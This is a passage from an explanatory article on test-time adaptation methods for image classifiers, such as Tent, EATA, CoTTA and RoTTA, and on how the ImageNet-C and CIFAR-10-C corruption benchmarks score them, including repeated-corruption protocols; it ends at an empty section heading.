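# ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C with repeated corruptions: what the evaluations measure and where they mislead

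## Background: image classifiers that adapt while they are tested

Researchers test image classifiers on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two sets of deliberately degraded photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure robustness to ordinary damage rather than worst-case attacks. Each set applies 15 corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, to the test images of a well-known collection, with each corruption at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strongest).

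An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including airplane and deer, and ImageNet has 1,000. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of stacked layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to turn the numbers from the layer below into new numbers, called activations. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and changes the weights to raise the probability of the correct class.

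A network trained this way works well on photographs like those in its training set and often badly on others. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran a standard CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. It misclassified 9.3% of the images with altered brightness, 46.9% of the defocused ones and 72.3% of those with Gaussian noise, for an average error of 43.5% over the 15 corruptions. The corruptions change the distribution of the inputs but not the correct labels, which statisticians call covariate shift. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recorded activations inside a network and found that corrupted images can push them outside the range that occurred in training. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

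### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation means updating a model on unlabelled test images while it is in use. It begins from the source model, the classifier as training on clean images left it. Test images arrive in batches, often of 64 or 200. For each batch the method produces predictions, computes a quantity from the images and the predictions alone, and changes the weights so as to lower that quantity:

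θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇L(x(t); θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the weights when batch t arrives, x(t) is the images in that batch, α is the step size, and L is the loss, the quantity to lower. In ordinary training, L compares the predictions with the correct labels. At test time there are no labels, so L has to be computed from the model's own output, which causes most of the problems in this field.

Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) distinguish two hazards in their survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. One is error accumulation, in which a wrong prediction feeds an update that makes further wrong predictions more likely. The other is forgetting, by which they chiefly mean losing the general competence that the source model had before deployment.

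Methods also differ in whether they predict or update first. The entropy method Tent predicts on each batch before updating, so the update affects only the next batch. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) describes the general scheme as updating on each batch before making the final predictions for it.

### Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics

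Many of the networks in this literature contain batch-normalization layers. Such a layer treats each channel of activations (roughly, the output of one learned feature detector) separately. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and rescales the result with two learned parameters, γ and β:

output = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

During training, the network computes μ and σ from the current batch and stores a running average of them to use at test time. These stored values don't fit corrupted images. If noise raises a channel's mean activation from 2 to 5, subtracting the stored mean of 2 leaves a mean of 3 instead of 0, and this shift passes on to the next layer.

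The cheapest repair is to compute μ and σ afresh from the test batch, which is what Nado and colleagues did. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, studied the same repair and added a way of blending old and new statistics for small batches:

μ(used) = N/(N+n) · μ(source) + n/(N+n) · μ(test)

The variance follows the same rule. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 16 and n = 64, the test batch contributes four fifths of the mean. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, full re-estimation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, and batches of only eight images raised it to 48.6%. But Schneider and colleagues found no gain for a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and Nado and colleagues had mixed results with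 pre-trained networks and with more natural kinds of shift.

Re-estimation doesn't change the learned weights. If it uses only the current batch, nothing carries over to the next one, so errors can't build up during a long test. This makes it a useful control for methods that update the weights.

### Minimizing entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Tent re-estimates μ and σ on every batch and then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, so as to lower the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

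H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over all classes c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. The update for γ is γ ← γ − α ∂H/∂γ, and β changes in the same way. The case for this loss is empirical. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so certainty can be used as an imperfect substitute for a label.

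An example with two classes, cat and dog, shows both the mechanism and its weakness. Suppose the model gives a picture probability 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.673, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. It falls as the probability of cat rises, to 0.325 at 0.9 and zero at 1. Let s be the network's raw score for cat minus its raw score for dog, before it converts them into probabilities. Here s = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and the slope of the entropy with respect to s is −s · 0.6 · 0.4, or about −0.097. One gradient descent step with learning rate 1 raises s to 0.503 and the probability of cat to 0.623. The slope is steeper there, so the next step is larger.

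This calculation doesn't use the picture's true label. The step helps if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the step cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.400 to 0.377. A supervised step of the same size, using the label "dog", would have lowered the probability of cat to about 0.45 and changed the answer to dog.

Real updates are less direct, because all images in a batch share γ and β. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Tent relies on the other images in the batch to prevent this. This works as long as most of the confident predictions are right and the batch is varied. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, averaged over all corruptions and severities, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the normalization statistics alone.

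### Filtering samples and penalizing drift

If uncertain predictions give unreliable updates, an adaptation method can leave those predictions out. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted a model on different portions of a test set and found that including the images with the highest-entropy predictions reduced accuracy. Their method, ETA, keeps Tent's loss but applies two filters before each update.

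The first filter drops every image whose entropy exceeds 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. This threshold is 2.76 for ImageNet and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. For two classes it would be 0.28, which admits only predictions that give one class a probability of about 0.92 or more, so the filter would drop the 0.6/0.4 picture. Among the remaining images, those with lower entropy get more weight. ETA's second filter removes redundant images by skipping any whose prediction is too similar to a moving average of earlier predictions. On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter lowered Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and both filters together lowered it to 65.0%. The number of images used for updates fell from 50,000 to 19,121.

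EATA is ETA with a penalty on drift. It adds to the loss the term

β Σ ω(i) · (θ(i) − θ₀(i))²

where θ₀(i) is the value of parameter i in the source model and ω(i) estimates how much the model's behaviour on clean images depends on that parameter. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β of batch normalization.) The weights ω(i) are Fisher information values, the average squared gradients of the loss on a small set of clean images that the source model itself has labelled. Important parameters are thus held tightly and unimportant ones loosely.

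The penalty made almost no difference to the error on corrupted images, but it helped the model retain what it had already learned. When Niu and colleagues let adaptation continue through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without a reset, Tent's accuracy fell towards zero after the first three, on both corrupted and clean images. EATA kept good accuracy on corrupted images and stayed close to its original accuracy on clean ones. However, the entropy filter removes only doubtful predictions. Confident mistakes pass through it and get extra weight, and Maharana and colleagues cite several later analyses in which confidence was a poor guide to correctness under severe shift.

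### Learning from a slowly averaged teacher

A different remedy is to take the training signal from a steadier copy of the model. CoTTA, the method of Wang, Fink and colleagues, keeps two networks that start out identical to the source model. The teacher's predictions serve as pseudo-labels, that is, as substitutes for the missing labels, and the student changes its weights to match them. The teacher then moves a small way towards the student:

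θ(teacher) ← a · θ(teacher) + (1 − a) · θ(student)

With the typical value a = 0.999, each update closes a thousandth of the gap, so a burst of bad batches affects the teacher slowly. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of predictions. Unlike entropy minimization, it leaves the student unchanged when the two agree, for example when both give the cat-or-dog picture 0.6 for cat. When they disagree, it moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's, even if the teacher is wrong.

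CoTTA has two further parts. When the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its own predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image. After each update, every weight of the student also has a 1% chance of being reset to its source value, so after 100 updates about 63% of the weights have been reset at least once. This lets CoTTA train all the network's weights instead of only γ and β. In one pass through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the error was 18.3% with the teacher alone, 17.4% with averaging added, and 16.2% with random resets added as well. Tent's error on the same test was 20.7%.

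*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) introduces RoTTA, which also uses a slow teacher with the same rate of 0.001, but trains only γ and β. Its other parts address a problem with the order in which images arrive.

### Episodic runs, continual runs and label-correlated streams

The performance of these methods depends on when the test restores the source model. An episodic run restores it before each new corruption. In a continual run, the model goes through successive corruptions without being restored by the test, although a method may reset itself. The table shows the weights in use when each of four batches arrives, two with noise and two with fog.

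| | Batch 1 (noise) | Batch 2 (noise) | Batch 3 (fog) | Batch 4 (fog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic run | source model | updated on batch 1 | source model | updated on batch 3 |
| Continual run | source model | updated on batch 1 | updated on batches 1–2 | updated on batches 1–3 |

The usage is not uniform. Niu and colleagues reserve "episodic" for a reset after every single batch and call a continual run "lifelong".

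An episodic run requires information about when the corruption changes, which a deployed system would rarely have. The choice between an episodic and a continual run can determine whether learning improves on re-estimating statistics alone. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments of Wang, Fink and colleagues, Tent had an error of 18.6% in an episodic run and 20.7% in a continual run, compared with 20.4% for re-estimated statistics without learning. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent collapsed in the continual run. Its error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, where the source model's error was 41.2%.

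The order of the classes also matters. In a label-correlated stream, images of the same class arrive close together, so each batch contains few classes. For example, a stream might have 16 images, four each of cats, dogs, ships and trucks, split into four batches of four. Shuffling would give most batches a mixture of classes. A label-correlated stream with the same images might instead have three cats and a dog, then three dogs and a cat, then three ships and a truck, then three trucks and a ship. Researchers usually generate such streams with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random class proportions. A smaller value of its parameter δ makes the correlation stronger. Yuan and colleagues use δ = 0.1.

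Clustering images by class distorts the statistics that batch normalization re-estimates from each batch. When a batch is mostly cats, its mean activation reflects cats as much as the corruption, and subtracting it removes part of the evidence that the images show cats. On a label-correlated CIFAR-10-C stream at severity 5, Yuan and colleagues measured an error of 75.2% for re-estimated statistics, 86.0% for Tent and 83.2% for CoTTA, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted source model.

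RoTTA had an error of 25.2% on that stream. It normalizes with statistics that move only 5% of the way towards new values at each update, so one lopsided batch has little effect. It also trains on a memory of 64 stored images instead of the incoming batch. The memory reserves equal room for each class, as judged by the model's own predictions, and favours images that are recent and have low entropy. Yuan and colleagues changed one part at a time. The error rose to 75.4% with ordinary test-batch statistics, to 47.1% without the memory, and to 78.2% with entropy minimization in place of the teacher. The last two results show that stable normalization alone is not sufficient.

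### The present field and other methods

Maharana and colleagues sort adaptation methods into those defined by their loss, those that update a small selection of parameters, and those that add components such as a teacher, small trainable modules or adjustable inputs. They also describe a move from convolutional networks, which the experiments above used, to vision transformers. Vision transformers generally use layer normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, so they have no batch statistics to re-estimate. Results for batch normalization therefore may not apply to them.

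Seven other methods recur in tests with repeated corruptions. Hoang and colleagues proposed PeTTA and compared it with the other six. ROID comes from *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023).

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| ROID | Continually averages the current weights with the source weights, and weights images to keep the predictions diverse |
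| TRIBE | Combines self-training across three networks with class-balanced normalization |
| RMT | Trains a student from a teacher with a symmetric cross-entropy loss, which is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels |
| MECTA | Replaces batch normalization with a variant that needs less memory |
| LAME | Leaves every parameter alone and revises only the predictions, so that similar images in a batch tend to get the same label |
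| PeTTA | Measures how far the model's features have drifted from the source, and with greater drift slows the teacher and strengthens the pull back |
| RDumb | Adapts as usual but restores the source model at fixed intervals |

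## What the two benchmarks contain and how they are scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and CIFAR-10-C from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They applied each of 15 main corruptions to every image at five severities. This produced 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C and 750,000 in CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions fall into four families, and each family has one extra corruption that doesn't count towards the main score.

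| Family | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate effects with a known cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise from bit errors, and zoom blur from a camera moving quickly towards an object. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. They saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph in the Gaussian noise set also has slight JPEG damage.

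CIFAR-10-C takes much less compute to run than ImageNet-C because its images are only 32 × 32 pixels, but its results are a poor guide to results on ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger images.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

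ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. They allow any other training data, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the test set, such as uniform noise.

The four extra corruptions let researchers choose settings without using the main 15. Schneider and colleagues used them to choose N, a free parameter in their formula for blending old and new normalization statistics. They tried values from 1 to 1,024 and kept the one that performed best.

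Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) objected in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the extra corruptions are too similar to the main ones for this purpose. For instance, speckle noise differs from Gaussian noise mainly by being stronger in brighter pixels. A setting that works on speckle noise will probably work on Gaussian noise too, but this is weak evidence that it will work on a different kind of corruption.

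### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Let E(s,c) be the percentage of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet images:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 main corruptions:

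mCE = (1/15) · Σ_c CE(c)

Dividing by AlexNet's error compensates for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Averaged over severities, AlexNet's error is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness, so one percentage point of error counts about 1.6 times as much on brightness as on impulse noise. Because of this division, mCE is not an error rate, although authors write it as a percentage. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but misclassifies 60.8% of the images, and a model worse than AlexNet can have an mCE above 100%.

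A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate in general. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. The formula in their paper has no inner brackets, so it could also mean subtracting the clean error only once. Their published values fit only the version above, which subtracts it at every severity.

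The two measures can disagree. The following example uses invented numbers and only two corruptions, with errors already averaged over the five severities.

| | Clean error | Error with noise | Error with altered brightness | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 20% | 70% | 40% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Model B | 35% | 75% | 45% | 79.2% | 65% |

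For model A, mCE is the average of 70/90 and 40/60. Its relative mCE is the average of (70 − 20)/(90 − 40) and (40 − 20)/(60 − 40), both of which equal 1. For model B, mCE is the average of 75/90 and 45/60, and relative mCE is the average of 40/50 and 10/20. Model A has the better mCE, but model B has the better relative mCE because corruption adds fewer mistakes to the ones it already makes. Model A is the better choice for practical use because it makes fewer mistakes on every type of image in the table.

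The same reversal occurs with real networks. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% against 84.7%) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks from AlexNet to ResNet had become more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they had become more accurate on all images.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, control for clean accuracy in another way. They fit a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on clean ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

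ρ = accuracy(shifted) − β(accuracy(clean))

These corrections matter most when the compared models differ in clean accuracy. Papers on test-time adaptation usually apply all their methods to the same source model, so there is less to correct for.

### From single images to batches

Until 2020, ImageNet-C evaluations tested models that classify each image independently, which Schneider and colleagues call the ad hoc setting. Even after 10,000 foggy images, such a model processes the next one exactly as it did the first.

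They argued that this understates the robustness attainable in many applications, because corruptions often persist. An X-ray machine leaves the same artefacts on every scan, dirt stays on the lens of a factory camera, and a car in a sandstorm records thousands of similar frames. The system then has plenty of unlabelled examples of the corruption and could adapt to them. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting three scores, in which the model may use 1, 8 or all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity to re-estimate its normalization statistics. For ResNet-50 with batch normalization, mCE was 76.7% without adaptation, 65.0% with eight images and 62.2% with all 50,000. (In the last case the model has access to the whole set before anyone scores it, which a live system would not.)

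Adaptation also changed which training scheme scored better. Without it, a ResNet-50 trained with adversarially learned noise had an mCE of 63.4% (lower is better), compared with 65.3% for AugMix, a scheme that overlays copies of an image altered by randomly chosen simple operations. With adapted statistics, AugMix had the lower mCE, at 51.0% compared with 53.6%.

The argument depends on the corruption persisting from image to image, which Schneider and colleagues tested by shuffling ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities. Re-estimating the statistics then barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, did better than the adapted batch-normalization network on the shuffled set, with an error of 57.3%, but much worse on the usual sorted set, with an mCE of 72.4% against 62.2%.

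Methods such as Tent and CoTTA also change the model's weights during testing, which arguably conflicts with the rule against training on the test corruptions, even though they use no labels. A good score with these methods shows that the model can adapt to a corruption while encountering it, which is a different ability from handling the corruption without adapting.

### Severity 5 and the plain average

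Adaptation researchers use the same images but score models differently. The standard protocol that Maharana and colleagues describe is a continual run at severity 5, without the four milder severities. The score is the plain average of the error rates, which are no longer divided by AlexNet's errors.

Testing only at severity 5 simplifies comparison, but it changes what the score represents. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies, and the original benchmark weights the five severities equally. Dropping the other four amounts to assuming that every image is as badly damaged as the benchmark allows.

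Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured how much this matters. They ran three methods episodically on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using a WideResNet-28-10 source model, 10,000 images per combination and batches of 200. They tested continual adaptation separately, on one long stream. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions.

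| Severity | Source model | Re-estimated statistics | Tent | EATA | Gain from Tent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 90.41% | 3.97 |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 88.39% | 7.78 |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 86.55% | 12.63 |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 83.48% | 17.15 |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 79.69% | 24.93 |

Tent's gain averages 13.29 points over all severities and is nearly twice that at severity 5. If 90% of images had severity 1 and 10% had severity 5, these figures would imply a gain of about 6 points.

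The type of corruption mattered as much as its severity. Tent gained 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. The source model is already fairly accurate on most of the weather corruptions, so there is less to recover. Its lowest accuracy was 27.1%, on impulse noise at severity 5. Tent raised this to 67.0%, and re-estimating the statistics alone raised it to 63.7%.

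Adaptation made the model less accurate than the source model in a few mild combinations of corruption and severity, 6 of the 75 for Tent and 7 for each of the other two methods. These were brightness at severities 1 to 3, contrast, defocus blur and fog at severity 1, and, for the other two methods, fog at severity 2. The source model was already at least 90% accurate on all of them. The losses were small. At brightness severity 1, they were 1.14 points for Tent and 0.79 for re-estimated statistics. But an evaluation at severity 5 would not show these losses, and a camera that mostly takes good pictures would mostly work in conditions like these.

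In a continual run, adaptation can also increase error at severity 5. In the CIFAR-10-C results collected by Maharana and colleagues, Tent had an error of 12.2% on brightness, the eleventh corruption in the sequence, compared with 9.3% for the source model and 8.4% for re-estimated statistics. This increase isn't visible in Tent's average over the 15 corruptions, which is far better than the source model's.

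Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the ranking of the three methods is uncertain because the confidence intervals for their gains overlap. But those intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave far more room for improvement than others, which affects all three methods alike, so a direct comparison on the same 75 combinations would be more informative. Tent's average was ahead at every severity, by 0.5 to 1.9 points over re-estimated statistics.

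They also found that EATA performed almost the same as re-estimated statistics, with an average difference of only 0.09 points, and suggested that its reliability filter had restricted learning. EATA's other filter is a more likely cause. In their version, it discards any image whose prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over CIFAR-10's ten classes, a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, and less confident predictions have higher values. The filter would therefore reject nearly every image after the first batch. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a completely confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.03, so confident predictions would pass. The result probably reflects an unsuitable threshold for CIFAR-10 and is weak evidence about EATA in general.

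Many adaptation papers also use 5,000 ImageNet photographs per corruption instead of 50,000. This makes each error rate less precise. At an error of 60%, the standard error rises from about 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. It also shortens the adaptation. With batches of 64, a method gets 79 updates per corruption instead of 782, which leaves less time for slow methods to improve or unstable ones to fail.

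Batch size also affects the number of updates. On six of the corruptions, at severities 3 and 5, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with batches of 128, but fell to 84.8% with batches of 512. Accuracy kept rising with batch size when only the statistics were re-estimated. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates, which may explain the difference, though Guha Majumdar and Saha did not vary the two separately.

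### Similarity between training and test corruptions

The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on similar distortions produced by a different algorithm. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on images overlaid with altered copies of themselves. Models trained with shifted or otherwise geometrically altered copies did much better on motion blur than a model trained on clean images, while models trained with altered colours did not. None had trained on motion blur, but several shifted copies of an image on top of each other look like a blur.

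To measure such resemblances, they represented each distortion by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many samples of the scheme:

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

Here a is a sampled training distortion, c is a sample of the corruption, and f gives the average change in activations. The formula takes the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples, so a scheme that occasionally produces something like impulse noise still helps against impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues calculated this distance for 512 training schemes. Its rank correlation with test error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, meaning that closer schemes tended to have lower error. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

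They then built a new test set to evaluate the training schemes without the resemblance. They selected the ten corruptions least similar to those in ImageNet-C from 30 candidates, and adjusted the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training had about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows error rates for some of the training schemes.

| Training scheme | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Improvement over ordinary training, old and new (points) |
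|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of Gaussian noise to training images, are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent decline, so the new set is not simply harder. The exact figures depend on the choice of corruptions. When Mintun and colleagues left out two of the ten, AutoAugment's advantage almost disappeared as well.

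*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation, or training on altered images, as still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so the problem remains current. It affects adaptation experiments through the source model. A model trained with AugMix starts closer to some test corruptions than to others, which leaves an adaptation method less to correct on the closer ones. Mintun and colleagues also found that the link between similarity and error persisted when they kept the weights fixed and only re-estimated the normalization statistics on the distorted images. Adapting to one corruption should therefore help most with others that resemble it.

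### Synthetic and real corruptions

Researchers have disputed since 2020 whether results on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs. Taori and colleagues compared the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models on synthetic corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. For models with special training or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24. This is good evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence on whether synthetic fog is a good substitute for real fog, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not corrupted.

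For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on synthetic blur tracked results on real blur. Training with altered images also helped on paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It hardly helped with a change of country. Whatever the training method, error rates on photographs of shop fronts were roughly twice as high in France as in North America. Mintun and colleagues suggest that these findings could be consistent if robustness to a synthetic corruption transfers only to real images that resemble it. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) lends support to this explanation by reporting selections of synthetic corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks do.

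More recent evidence comes from driving scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models that assign a class to every pixel and compared their performance on the 15 synthetic corruptions with their performance on real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow. They used severity 3, considering severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The correlation between the two averages was 0.76. For individual conditions it ranged widely:

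| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so the name of a corruption is a poor guide to what its score predicts. The average over many corruptions is still a reasonable guide to which model copes better with bad weather. The comparison used fixed models, so it doesn't show whether a method that adapts well to synthetic snow also adapts well to real snow.

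Schneider and colleagues also tested adaptation on natural images. Re-estimating ResNet-50's statistics gained 11.5 points on ImageNet-C, but only 3.9 points on artistic renditions, 2.2 points on ObjectNet (everyday objects in varied scenes), and nothing on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, the error stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues attribute the differences to whether the images in a batch share a systematic change. Images in ImageNet-C always do, because the benchmark applies one corruption to the whole set, which makes it an unusually favourable test for methods that adapt to batches.

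A newer objection is that the corruptions are now familiar to many models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that LAION, a huge collection of pictures from the web, contains images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. Models trained on such data may do well because their training images included blur and JPEG damage. As a replacement, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The scores of nine models trained on LAION data had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on the new set, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. Some of that spread is by design, since they set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

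The corruptions are still new to the networks in most of the adaptation experiments described so far, because those networks were trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The objection applies more strongly as researchers move to models trained on web data.

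## Revisiting the same corruptions: the protocol and its results

An ordinary continual run presents each corruption once, but many cameras work under conditions that recur. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, which goes through the same changes of light every day. A model that keeps adapting might do better each time a condition returns, because it has been exposed to it before, or worse, because its mistakes have accumulated. To find out which, researchers run the model through the list of corruptions repeatedly.

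### The repeated run

In a repeated run, the model goes through the same D corruptions in the same order for K cycles. The run is continual, meaning the test never restores the source model. With three corruptions and two cycles, the order might be noise, blur, fog, noise, blur, fog. When noise returns, the model has already updated its weights on noise, blur and fog.

Let E(k,d) be the percentage of images that the model misclassifies under corruption d in cycle k. The error of one cycle is the average over the corruptions, and the error of the whole run is the average over the cycles:

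E(k) = (1/D) Σ_d E(k,d)

Ē = (1/K) Σ_k E(k)

The protocol scores each prediction when the model makes it, while the weights are still changing. The source model never changes, so its error is a flat baseline for the curve of E(k).

If a model's error rises during a single pass over 15 different corruptions, the later ones may be harder. When every cycle contains the same corruptions, their difficulty can't explain a rise from E(1) to E(K). Guha Majumdar and Saha apply the same reasoning to a shorter stream by comparing the first and second visits to a corruption. Comparing the two halves of the stream would have mixed the effect of time with differences in difficulty.

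### From ten rounds to 20 cycles

In the 2022 paper that introduced CoTTA, Wang, Fink and colleagues tested a model that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. They showed it images of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. With CoTTA, performance showed no obvious decline.

Hoang and colleagues consider that test too easy because it did not cluster the images by class. This objection applies better to image classification than to street scenes, where a single picture already contains several classes, such as road, sky and cars. Their own protocol, recurring test-time adaptation, repeats the label-correlated stream of Yuan and colleagues 20 times. All corruptions have severity 5. In the main experiments, every cycle uses the same order, beginning with motion blur, snow and fog and ending with pixelation, JPEG compression and impulse noise. The Dirichlet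 parameter is 0.1 for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and 0.01 for CIFAR-100-C.

CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images per corruption, which makes 150,000 per cycle and 3 million over 20 cycles. For ImageNet-C, Hoang and colleagues use the common subset of 5,000 images per corruption, or 1.5 million over the full run. With batches of 64, a method makes about 47,000 updates on CIFAR-10-C and 23,000 on ImageNet-C. They chose 20 cycles because that was enough to show the gradual decline of existing methods, so a slower decline in another method could go undetected.

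The PeTTA experiments kept the settings of rival methods as close as possible to the originals. But the default for all experiments was the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, so some rivals may have run with a learning rate that their inventors did not choose. A smaller rate could delay a decline. The experiments also compared five strengths of PeTTA's pull towards the source model, using the benchmarks themselves. The choice made little difference, with average error on CIFAR-10-C ranging from 22.7% to 24.1%.

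### Two definitions of collapse

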